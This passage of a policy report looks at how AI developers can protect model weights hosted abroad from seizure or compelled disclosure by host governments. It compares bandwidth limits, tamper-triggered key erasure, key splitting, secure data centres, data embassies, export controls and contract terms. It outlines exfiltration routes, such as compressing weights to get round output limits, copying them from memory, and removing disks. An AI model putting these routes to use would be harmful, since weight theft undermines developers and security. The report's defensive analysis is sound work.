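The slower limit is still enough for a small service. One megabit holds about 125,000 characters of plain text, or roughly 30,000 tokens, so sending one every second would supply about 600 people at once at 50 tokens a second each. Such a limit protects large sites less well than small ones, because a site serving 100,000 people at that rate would need about 160 megabits a second, enough for someone to copy the weights in 14 hours by stopping all other traffic.

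*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that thieves can compress the weights before sending them. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would cut the transfer from 93 days to 23. Developers can use compression too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses better than weights, so a developer can compress the answers and set a tighter limit. It also suggests letting a weaker model write the answers and ask the strongest model only short questions, so that the strongest model could run behind a very strict limit.

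A developer can combine the limit with a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends. Then a technician who received a secret order could not start a transfer from inside the building.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose enforcing the limit in hardware so that nobody can lift it by changing a setting. But the device restricts only the cable it is attached to, so a government that controls the building can run another cable around it.

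An output limit also does not stop someone from removing the disks. A technician can carry a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive out of the building in minutes, leaving only encryption to protect the weights. The limit is therefore nearly useless when police seize the hardware. It is most useful against a secret order to one or two employees, who would have to keep copying for weeks without anyone noticing.

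### Erasing keys when someone opens the machine

Banks have long used security devices that erase their keys when sensors detect that someone is opening them. Thiergart and colleagues want similar protection for AI accelerators, covering the computing cores and memory as well as the part that stores keys, because the weights have to be unencrypted while the chip works on them. They say chip makers need years to develop such features, so AI developers have to ask for them early.

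The developer loses little by erasing the copy abroad, since it still has the original weights at home. Erasure also spares local employees the kind of dilemma Telenor faced in Myanmar, though an angry official may still blame the staff on site.

False alarms are a practical problem for tamper sensors. Technicians open machines to replace failed parts, and a system that erased its keys at every minor disturbance would be expensive to run. If the sensors are not sensitive enough, a careful attacker may get past them. The TEE.fail attack required only brief access to a server, so protecting the accelerator alone would not be enough.

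Timing also matters legally. As with logs, a developer should set up automatic erasure before any order arrives, when it has a plausible security reason for doing so. A host government could also forbid the feature in a licence, or order the operator to disable it before taking the machines.

### Splitting the key between countries

If one employee in California can release the key, the host government only needs to pressure that person or their employer. The developer can split the key so that several people have to agree to release it.

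Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a second secret number, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. It then gives each of three holders one point on the line: the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two holders can combine their points to work out the line and find the key, which is its value at x = 0. One holder alone cannot, because every possible key has a line that passes through that holder's point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

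If the holders are in the United States, Norway and Japan, no single government could get the key by ordering the holder on its territory to hand over a share. The service could also continue without one of the holders. But if all three work for subsidiaries of the same company, a court may decide that the parent controls every share, much as the Ontario judge treated OVH as a single business. Independent holders with their own duty to refuse would be safer, though the developer would then need their cooperation every time it restarted the service.

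Splitting the decryption key among several holders protects only copies of the weights that are still encrypted. The trusted execution environment (TEE) has to reassemble the key before it can run the model, and someone who breaks into the TEE at that point no longer needs the key holders. Splitting the key also does not protect the developer from its home government if the original weights are stored unencrypted in the home country.

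### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a building designed from the start to protect trained models against the most capable states. The building is meant to reach SL5, the level RAND judged out of reach in 2024. RAND now thinks developers could build such a centre with proven technology.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, so that breaking into one does not give access to the rest. Some parts are connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A diode could, for example, let prompts in without letting the weights out. Answers still have to leave, so RAND also proposes tightly defined rules for messages between the parts. Engineers would use formal methods, or mathematical proofs, to check that these rules work as intended.

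RAND acknowledges that the centre would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A company that adds features to its commercial service every week and lets its models search the web would find these restrictions hard to accept. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and trial projects, and does not expect it to replace ordinary data centres.

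Restricted physical access is also the hardest condition to guarantee abroad. Walls and guards can keep out a foreign spy, but guards in a host country are subject to local law, and the police can order them to open the door. The technical separation would still slow compliance with an assistance order, because staff could not easily install new software. RAND's centre therefore seems best suited to a developer's home country, or to a host whose government has agreed not to enter.

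Thiergart and colleagues' draft is stricter still and forbids any link between the protected network and outside networks. That suits a laboratory using its best model for its own research but rules out serving ordinary customers. Their task force hopes to make such security possible by 2028 or 2029.

### Computing without decrypting

In principle, a machine could run a model without ever decrypting the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as calculating with the originals. The host could keep every machine and inspect every chip without learning the weights, and the developer would not have to trust NVIDIA or Intel.

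The method is slow, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet usable at the scale and performance that AI services need. THOR, a system published in 2024, took about ten minutes on one accelerator to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters. Unencrypted, the same job takes a fraction of a second. Even a hundredfold speedup since then would leave the encrypted job at about six seconds, for a model roughly one nine-thousandth the size of the trillion-parameter example.

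THOR also solves an easier problem than hiding the weights from a host government, because it hides only the user's text, and the company running the model can still read the weights. To hide the weights, the developer would have to encrypt them too, which would make each multiplication slower. The answers would be encrypted with the developer's key, so each one would have to be sent back to the developer's home country for decryption before the user could read it. That would bring back much of the delay that running the model abroad was meant to avoid.

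### How the measures compare

For the example deployment, a sensible combination is confidential computing with a key server in the developer's home country, approval that must be renewed regularly, and a strict output limit. This would defeat most disclosure orders and make a secret assistance order much harder to carry out. A host government with skilled engineers and uninterrupted access to the machines might still succeed, so the developer should not send the weights abroad if losing them would be catastrophic.

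The table assumes that the host government serves its orders on people and companies in its own country.

| Measure | Disclosure order | Assistance order | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights at home | No weights to hand over | Staff can help intercept local traffic but cannot reach the weights | No weights on the site |
| Disk encryption alone, key at home | Yields an unreadable file | Weak: an administrator may copy the weights from memory | Protects the disks but not machines that are still running |
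| Confidential computing, key server at home | Yields an unreadable file | Stops ordinary administrators; physical attacks may succeed | The developer can refuse new keys; running machines remain exposed |
| Output limit | Does not stop staff handing over disks | Slows secret copying over the network | Almost no protection |
| Key erasure on tampering | Little effect unless someone opens the machine | Hinders physical attacks, unless staff can disable it | Strong if it works before anyone reads the memory |
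| Key split between countries | No holder can release the key alone | Does not protect weights already in memory | Protects the disks but not running machines |
| RAND's secure data centre | Staff have little access to hand over | Fixed software and separation make changes difficult | Depends on who controls the building |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yields only encrypted weights | The machines never hold readable weights | Strong, but far too slow for large models |

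## Treaties, export controls and contracts as protection

Hardware protection is weakest against a government that can give its engineers physical access to the machines for as long as they need. A host state can bind itself by treaty not to do this. An export control binds the companies that hold the weights and gives them a reason to refuse the host government. A contract binds only its signatories, which seldom include the host government.

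### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that the host country agrees to treat as subject to another country's law. Estonia arranged the first one in Luxembourg, so that its government could keep working if an attack or disaster disabled its computers at home. Nobody knew whether the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects ordinary embassies, would also protect servers. Laura Kask, who worked on the project for Estonia, explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that the country did not want to be the first to test the question in court.

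The two prime ministers therefore signed a separate agreement on 20 June 2017. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the full text and the government's notes. Article 3 exempts the premises from search and requisition, and no Luxembourg official, soldier or police officer may enter without Estonia's approval. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process. The stored data count as Estonian state archives, which the authorities also may not search or seize.

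The agreement presumes Estonia's approval for Luxembourg to enter only in a fire or another emergency that could endanger safety and requires immediate protective measures. The clause seems meant for firefighters, though an official might try to apply it more broadly. If Luxembourg broke the agreement, Estonia could take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision would be final. Either country can withdraw but must give 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then give the equipment and data to Estonia's representative and nobody else.

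An AI developer could not use this arrangement. It covers equipment Estonia owns and data Estonia stores, and Estonia would breach it by using the rooms for anything else. The notes also state that it gives no privileges to individuals, so a technician working there has no more protection from arrest than anyone else in Luxembourg. The second such embassy in Luxembourg also belongs to a state, Monaco, and dates to July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

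### Saudi Arabia's draft law

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator, CST, asked for comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law that would open data embassies to companies. Despite its title, the draft has little to do with AI. It would create three kinds of "hub", each of which could be a whole data centre or a clearly separated part of one.

| Hub | Who could use it | Immunity | Powers Saudi Arabia keeps |
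|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data | For staff, premises, communications, data and equipment, as a bilateral agreement defines | Entry in emergencies; termination |
| Extended | A company, if its government has a bilateral agreement and the Saudi authorities approve | Possibly the same; the draft is unclear | The same, plus ordinary Saudi law outside the hub |
| Virtual | A customer of an approved, Saudi-incorporated provider | None, but foreign courts have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content | Action against harmful content; termination |

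An extended hub would give a US developer the strongest protection. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) explains that the rules for private hubs also apply to extended ones unless the parties agree otherwise, but the law firm CMS, in *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), finds only a hint in the draft that extended hubs could have similar privileges. Either way, the developer would depend on the US government, which would have to negotiate an agreement with Saudi Arabia and guarantee the operator's good conduct.

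A virtual hub needs no such agreement. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), Saudi Arabia approves a "designated foreign state", whose law then governs the content. That state must be the one where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. If an American developer rented space from an approved provider, its weights would probably count as customer content, a term that covers software, applications and data. American courts could then issue binding orders to produce or preserve that content, according to Bird & Bird's *KSA*, and CMS expects the Saudi authorities to help enforce them. The virtual hub would largely replace Saudi orders with American ones, which would suit an American developer better than a Saudi customer who wanted to keep prompts from the American government.

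The exceptions are broad. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* reports that the Saudi authorities could "take action" if they reasonably believed that hosting some content in a virtual hub might harm the kingdom or any other state. The Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ceased. Under another clause, nothing in the law may prejudice Saudi safety, security or sovereignty. A virtual hub's protections would last for at least 120 days after termination, which is more than enough time for a developer to delete its weights if the government respects the deadline.

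Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, so no developer can currently rely on it. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* confirms that the law is not in force. The law firm Reed Smith says it would take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette.

Bahrain already has a law of this type. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), a white paper written with the consultancy Bain & Company, describes how it lets foreign law govern designated cloud environments, with case-by-case approval, so that data there can remain under Swiss law, for example. The white paper, which still called the Saudi law a draft in May 2026, notes that a host can set up this kind of arrangement faster than it can conclude a treaty. But Bahrain can repeal its statute without Switzerland's consent, whereas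 Luxembourg has a treaty obligation to Estonia.

The white paper offers governments a framework for negotiating data embassies. It recommends agreeing on who may access data and how to resolve disputes, and letting guests use end-to-end encryption without giving intermediaries a key. These terms are sensible for model weights too, although the framework is not binding and mainly concerns governments' own data.

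### Export controls as a reason to refuse

If the host government orders the cloud company's subsidiary to hand over the weights, but the developer's home government forbids their transfer without a licence, the company breaks one country's law whether or not it complies. It can ask the host's courts to cancel or narrow the order because of this conflict. It can also suggest that the host government apply to the home government for a licence, which would leave the two governments to negotiate the transfer.

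Courts do not always excuse a company from producing documents because foreign law forbids it. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the US Supreme Court held that a lower court should not have dismissed a Swiss company's lawsuit for failing to produce bank records that Swiss law barred it from disclosing. The company had made real efforts to comply and feared prosecution at home. But in *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Court held that American judges could still order French companies to produce documents despite a French law against disclosure. In deciding whether to do so, judges weigh factors such as the importance of the documents, whether the parties can get them another way, and each country's interests.

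The likelihood of punishment also matters. The Ontario judge in the OVH case gave little weight to the French statute because France rarely enforces it. US export law would be harder to dismiss, since a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and the government does prosecute. The law also covers transfers within a foreign country, so a technician who gave controlled weights to a local ministry would need a US licence. A host court might find that reach excessive, but it could hardly deny that the American parent faced a real risk.

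The argument works only if the host government listens to judges, or at least to foreign diplomats. It would not have stopped the soldiers in Myanmar. An American developer also cannot use US export law against the US government, because that government issues the licences.

China has used an export control when the United States was in effect the host. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to hand over the algorithm that chooses users' videos. Congress ordered a sale in 2024, and in January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of the American business to a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors. It reportedly licensed the algorithm to the venture instead of selling it. The export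 control gave Beijing a say in what happened to the technology, although it did not prevent ByteDance from losing control of the business.

### US controls on weights

No US rule written specifically for model weights is in force. There was one on paper from January 2025 to November 2026.

In the Biden administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs most export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. According to a summary on the legal website JD Supra, it set the threshold at 10^26 training operations and required a licence worldwide, including for transfers within a country. Exceptions helped companies from the United States and a small group of allies. A developer that received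 a demand for such weights in the Gulf could have replied that handing them over without a licence was a crime.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. But the entry for weights stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. A company that cited the entry to a foreign court during that time would have had roughly the same problem as OVH, because its own government had said it would not punish anyone.

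In June 2026 the US government showed that it could still restrict a model quickly, when it issued a directive banning foreign access to Mythos and Fable. The directive led Anthropic to withdraw both models. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country, so such a ban is hard to comply with without checking every user's nationality. The government lifted the ban once Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity.

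While that directive was in force, Anthropic would have had strong grounds for refusing a foreign government that wanted the models. In future, a developer that learned of a host's order could ask the US government to use the same power to forbid the transfer. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022. But a developer might hesitate to invite a restriction that could also close its business abroad, and it could not ask at all if a secrecy duty kept it from learning of the order.

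The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule. This also removes 4E091, the classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The new restrictions apply to chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 NVIDIA H100 chips. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is an American company or belongs to one. That exemption encourages American companies to run the chips in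 those countries, which keeps the operator subject to US orders.

General US export and sanctions law still applies to unpublished weights. It restricts transfers to embargoed countries and to organisations on US blacklists, and transfers for uses such as weapons of mass destruction. It would not normally stop a transfer to the government of France or the United Arab Emirates, so an American developer usually could not truthfully tell either government today that US law forbids it to hand over its weights.

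Even a strict export control does little once a copy of the weights is public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. For a host that has seized a large model, the obvious chokepoint is the supply of chips to run it.

### Laws against complying with foreign orders

Some countries forbid companies to obey foreign demands directly. France's blocking statute is the best-known such law, though its reputation rests largely on the 2007 conviction of a French lawyer, who was fined €10,000 for seeking information for use in an American lawsuit. Since 2022 companies have had to report foreign requests to a government office, which tells them whether the statute applies. China's Data Security Law bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without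 official approval.

The European Union's Data Act is more useful for weights because it protects non-personal data. Article 32, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing such data held in the EU if that access would conflict with EU or national law. Without an international agreement, a company may comply with a foreign order only under certain conditions, including that the order is specific and gives reasons, and that the foreign court can take account of the provider's legal interests. If an American agency ordered a US cloud company to produce a French developer's weights from Paris, the company would have to check these conditions first.

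These laws mostly protect data stored at home from foreign governments. Article 32 does not protect the same French developer's weights in Virginia, and it does not stop France from ordering the cloud company to hand over an American developer's weights in Paris. To protect weights held abroad, a developer needs its own country to have a law that still applies to them there, as export controls do. Governments can also agree to limit their own demands, as they have in CLOUD Act agreements, but those agreements do not cover a host country's orders concerning machines on its own soil.

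### What the Gulf agreements promise

When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the companies accepted a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which they had negotiated with the US and Emirati governments. The text is not public. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters the companies were considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre where access to chips and weights would be tightly restricted. Microsoft also said it could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London, without going to the Emirati courts.

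This gives G42 a reason to comply, but the public descriptions mostly cover companies' promises to governments and do not show whether the Emirati government promised anything about its own powers. The police could still enter the building, even if an arbitrator could make G42 pay for breaking the agreement.

The larger US–UAE deal of May 2025 provides for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with up to five gigawatts of power. The Commerce Department announced that American companies would run the data centres and offer American-managed cloud services. G42 is building the first large project, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The Emirates agreed to align its national security rules more closely with those of the United States and prevent the diversion of American technology. The published summaries do not specify who employs the technicians, whether they may be Emirati citizens,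 or who can enter the machine rooms.

The United States and Saudi Arabia announced an AI partnership in November 2025. The Commerce Department then allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. It did not publish the detailed conditions.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made the Emirati government and approved companies eligible for an exception that lets exporters ship some sensitive goods without individual licences. It largely kept the licence requirement for advanced chips.

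In these agreements, diversion mainly means chips or technology reaching China, so a host that copied a model for its own ministries might not be diverting anything. Neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia is publicly known to have promised not to order anyone to hand over weights. The unpublished texts may contain such a promise, but a developer should ask to see it before sending its best model.

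### What a contract can require

A developer's contract with a cloud company can require the company to report any government demand at once, hand over no more than the law requires, and challenge the demand if there are reasonable grounds. The EU has standard clauses like these for sending personal data abroad. If local law forbids the recipient from reporting a demand, the clauses require it to use its best efforts to have the ban lifted. A developer could adapt these clauses to cover model weights, encryption keys and requests to install software.

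Contract terms can also affect what an order reaches. A clause denying the subsidiary any right to obtain the key is good evidence when a court asks whether it has a legal right to do so. If the court instead asks what the subsidiary can get in practice, the clause helps only if headquarters actually refuses requests for the key.

The contract should also settle who pays if a government takes the weights. Many commercial contracts excuse a company that breaks its promises because a government forced it to. A state-linked landlord could invoke such a clause after its own government took the weights, so a developer would want the contract to exclude it. Gulf companies with assets abroad have some reason to take a developer's claims seriously, because courts in more than 170 countries recognise foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention.

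Another option is to give control to a trustee. From 2016 Microsoft offered a German cloud service in which T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customers' data. Microsoft's staff could not see the data without the trustee's permission, so the company had a good argument that it could not produce the data for an American court. Microsoft stopped taking new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021, after finding that customers wanted the features and connections of its worldwide cloud. The trustee was in Germany because the customers feared the United States, so a developer that fears the host government would need a trustee outside the host country.

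Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish counts of the demands they receive. Others have published a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret order, which they drop when it stops being true. Reddit's canary disappeared from its report for 2015, and readers inferred that the company had received a secret order. Canaries give little detail, and a judge might treat deliberately omitting one as a disclosure. For weights, the developer would need canaries from the cloud company and the building's owner, since they are more likely to receive an order.

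Israel reportedly obtained a much more precise signal from Google and Amazon, which have supplied its government with cloud services since 2021 under the $1.2 billion Project Nimbus contract. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the contract had secret terms for cases in which a foreign court or investigator obtained Israeli data and forbade the company to say so. The company was to pay Israel a sum based on the foreign country's telephone code: 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1), for example, or 3,900 for Italy (+39). If it could not even indicate the country, it was to pay 100,000 shekels. The payment was due within 24 hours of the data transfer.

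Google and Amazon denied that they evade their legal obligations. Former US prosecutors and other lawyers told the newspapers that such a payment could breach an American secrecy order, because a judge would probably consider what it communicated. There is no public evidence that either company has sent the signal. An AI developer that copied the clause would be asking the cloud company's staff to risk prosecution in the host country, and the warning would arrive only after the company had handed over the data.

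Israel could demand unusual terms because it was a government awarding a very large contract. Developers that buy enormous amounts of computing also have bargaining power, but they would do better to use it to keep the keys in their home country and to obtain a right to switch off the service without the operator's consent.

### If the host breaks its promise

Despite these protections, a sovereign can change its law. The Saudi cabinet could end a hub, Bahrain could repeal its statute, and any government could order the police to ignore a treaty. Arbitrators have no police to enforce their rulings, and compensation under investment law comes late, if at all.

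But embassies depend on the same kind of promise, and governments usually keep it even when they badly want someone inside. In 2012 Britain told Ecuador that a 1987 law might allow it to withdraw the diplomatic status of Ecuador's embassy in London and arrest Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. Ecuador made the threat public, and governments across Latin America protested. Britain never used the law, and its police entered the embassy only when Ecuador invited them in, almost seven years later.

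In April 2024, Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest Jorge Glas, a former vice-president of Ecuador. Mexico broke off relations and sued at the International Court of Justice, but Ecuador kept Glas in prison. A government that seized model weights could similarly keep them despite diplomatic retaliation, and it could even return the machines and still have a copy.

Taking a developer's weights may have worse consequences for a country that depends on the developer's home government. The Emirates would risk the export status it gained in July and its future supply of American chips, which its data centres will need long after the stolen model is obsolete. In its November rule, the Commerce Department threatens import restrictions and a worse export status for countries that tolerate evasion of its chip controls, and the department could use the same penalties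 against countries that take weights. France has much less to withhold from the United States. If Washington took a French developer's model in Virginia, Paris could protest and delay other cooperation, but it could not cut off the supply of American chips.

A host government faces no penalty for copying weights if nobody finds out. The World Economic Forum warns that "weak observability can defeat strong paper protections", and this is probably the main weakness of legal promises to protect weights. An agreement would need to guarantee surprise inspections and cameras that transmit abroad. It would also need to exempt the operator from any duty of secrecy that would stop it from informing the developer. No host government is publicly known to have promised such an exemption.

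## How likely governments are to demand weights

Many governments could lawfully demand a copy of a model's weights, but that doesn't mean they will. No such demand has become public, so past behaviour is little guide. An estimate has to start from what host governments would gain and lose from making one.

### The search for a known case

No government is publicly known to have legally compelled a developer or operator to hand over the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). The nearest cases are all American.

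In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Pentagon might have demanded either Claude without the contractual restrictions or a Claude retrained without its built-in safeguards. Neither would be a copy of the weights, but his analysis suggests how a dispute over a copy would go. The Act's regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic sells the use of Claude and could argue that a copy of the weights would be a new product. The government could reply that the weights already exist, and that the Act lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on almost any conditions. An earlier order by President Biden, since revoked, used another part of the Act to make developers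 report who held their weights and how they protected them, but didn't require developers to hand the weights over.

Other American demands have not required a copy of the weights either. In June 2026 the US government was reportedly asking Meta to share its models for review (Moon, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, 2026). That was a request, and a review may need only test access. In the newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code, but only in a secure room with no internet connection (Debevoise, *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up*, 2025). The same court gave users' conversations much less protection and ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them. An ordinary civil court would probably treat weights more like the source code than the conversations.

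The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no government has made such a demand. Laws in Britain, Australia, India and the United States can forbid the recipient of an order to reveal it. The British notice to Apple leaked within weeks, but an order to a cloud company's local subsidiary might involve only a handful of people, and the developer might not be told. Developers' published counts cover requests for user data, so a demand for weights might not appear in them even if it were legal to report it. Court records are also much easier to search in the United States than in most countries.

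The lack of publicly known demands proves little. If governments had made five such demands, and each had a one-in-five chance of becoming public by now, the chance that all five had stayed secret would still be about one in three. Governments have also had few opportunities to make such demands, since developers have only recently begun to put very valuable models in many countries.

### Why a host might hold back

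One reason to think the risk is small is that a government that took an American model would jeopardize its future access to chips, software updates and investment. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models. It also cites an index of national AI projects in which about 70% have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

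This restrains only a government that expects those supplies to continue. Rulers who have just seized power or are about to go to war may expect sanctions anyway, and the chips already installed will keep working for some time. The home government can also weaken the restraint by discouraging investment abroad. In November 2026 President Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad, but gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials, as Daly and Cooper (2026) reported in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. If he carried out the threat, fewer weights would go abroad, but countries that already host them would have less new investment to lose.

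Most governments can also buy what they want from a model. A paying customer gets each new version and needs no engineers to run it. A copy of the weights is useless without a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 accelerators to run its Kimi K3 model.

If a government uses a model as a service, someone else can cut off its access. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the US directive of June 2026 left two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The following month, CNBC's sources said the US government had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that it approves companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The developer also sets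 rules for using the service and may be able to read the prompts. A foreign intelligence agency looking for flaws in American software would be unlikely to want an American company to see its prompts.

A government that only wants a capable model of its own can download an open-weight one, such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. For translation, office work or ordinary programming, an open-weight model may be good enough that stealing a closed one isn't worth the trouble.

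For cyberattacks the gap was still large that month. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests by British and American government institutes on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, the best closed models took full control about 20 times on average and Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. But a government with the weights could also run the model without those safeguards, so this is the right comparison for estimating what a copy is worth.

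Open-weight models may also become harder to obtain. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) discusses what a ban on them might look like and whether a government could enforce one. Other governments would keep any copies they had already downloaded, but a ban could deprive them of the next version.

A stolen model also becomes outdated quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research suggesting that better algorithms alone halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a country could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computation. But a government could benefit from some uses well before then. A model that is exceptionally good at finding unknown software flaws could find hundreds in its first weeks, and each would remain useful until someone fixed it. An old model would also still be useful to a government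 that wants a backup in case its supplier cuts it off.

The remaining restraint is that the home government might retaliate, but it may hold back if it needs the host's oil, investment or military bases. Brookings warns that data centres abroad could also give host states leverage over the United States, because they would be so expensive to move.

Dependence on supplies, satisfaction with a paid service and fear of retaliation restrain a host only while it expects to stay on reasonable terms with the home government, so a war or a coup could remove all three in a week. Even in peacetime, a host that copies the weights secretly avoids losing supplies or facing retaliation as long as the copy stays secret. The argument from these restraints is therefore convincing for an open demand by a prosperous government with a long-term AI programme, but much less convincing for a secret demand for a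 model with unusual cyber abilities.

### What a host may reasonably want

A host government whose hospitals and courts use a model has good reason to ask for access, so that it can check whether the model treats people fairly, leaks data or contains hidden instructions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wants the United States to export more AI, recommends selling foreign governments "sovereign evaluations toolkits", hardware and software with which they can test American models themselves. Most such tests require only asking the model questions. A search for a hidden backdoor may require access to the weights, but inspectors could do that work on the developer's machines.

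Conner raises the possibility that the unpublished American testing framework may bar developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a developer that wanted to cooperate with a host government's inspectors might have to refuse, and the host would have more reason to compel it.

Criminal investigators occasionally have a reason to examine weights as well, for instance if they suspect that an employee sabotaged a model. A court could require the examination to take place in a secure room with no internet connection, as in the inspection of ChatGPT's source code.

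Continuity is the hardest interest to satisfy. A country that builds a model into its tax office or power grid needs a fallback if the supplier withdraws. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model as a reserve. They want governments to store the reserve model's weights locally, own enough machines to run it, and practise switching to it. They also recommend that governments negotiate guarantees from the supplier's home country, such as published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

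Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the United States follows much of this advice itself. A June 2026 presidential memorandum tells American national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their important systems. It's hard to call another government unreasonable for wanting the same. The history of satellite navigation suggests that promises alone may not satisfy such a government. European countries were American allies and could use GPS for free, but they paid for their own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny them the signal in a crisis.

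For a closed model, the obvious compromise is escrow, in which a neutral trustee holds a copy of the weights and releases it if the supplier stops the service. Software companies have long used escrow for source code, and it would work for weights if the developer went bankrupt. But if the developer's own government had ordered the withdrawal, it would probably forbid the release too. Helping the host set up an open-weight reserve is less of a burden on the developer and gives the host one less reason to want the closed weights, although the reserve would not match the closed model's cyber capability.

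### Which work belongs in which country

Brookings began a nine-month project in August 2026 on the security of AI data centres built overseas. Its opening paper treats the host's jurisdiction as a separate risk from theft, dependence on the host and physical attack. It observes that even close allies may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. This is a useful addition, because RAND's list of attacks had no separate entry for such powers. The paper does not estimate how likely governments are to use them. Later papers are to compare the powers in different countries. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, supports the project, and Google has an interest in where the United States lets companies build, though Brookings says its authors' views are their own.

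The project's main question is which work companies should do in which countries, and on what conditions. Training, unlike serving users, can happen almost anywhere with enough power. Brookings is particularly concerned about sites that develop new models. These sites also run unreleased models for research. Distance from users matters little for that work, so a developer has a good case for keeping its unreleased weights at home while serving older models abroad.

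Brookings also describes the Iranian drone attacks of 1 March 2026, which damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. A treaty with the host country can't prevent an attack by a third country. An attack could also lead the host to demand the weights, because a government at war may invoke emergency powers just when the developer has lost contact with the site and can't tell who has the disks.

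Researchers who favour building in the Gulf accept many of these dangers. They argue that the region has electricity and capital that American developers need, and that China will supply the Gulf states if the United States refuses. In return they want encrypted weights, vetted suppliers, regular attempts to break into the systems, and outside audits. They also describe the Gulf states' alignment with the United States as a practical bargain that could change if another partner offered more. A host that has no use for a copy of the weights when it signs may therefore want one five years later, which is a reason to repeat the audits.

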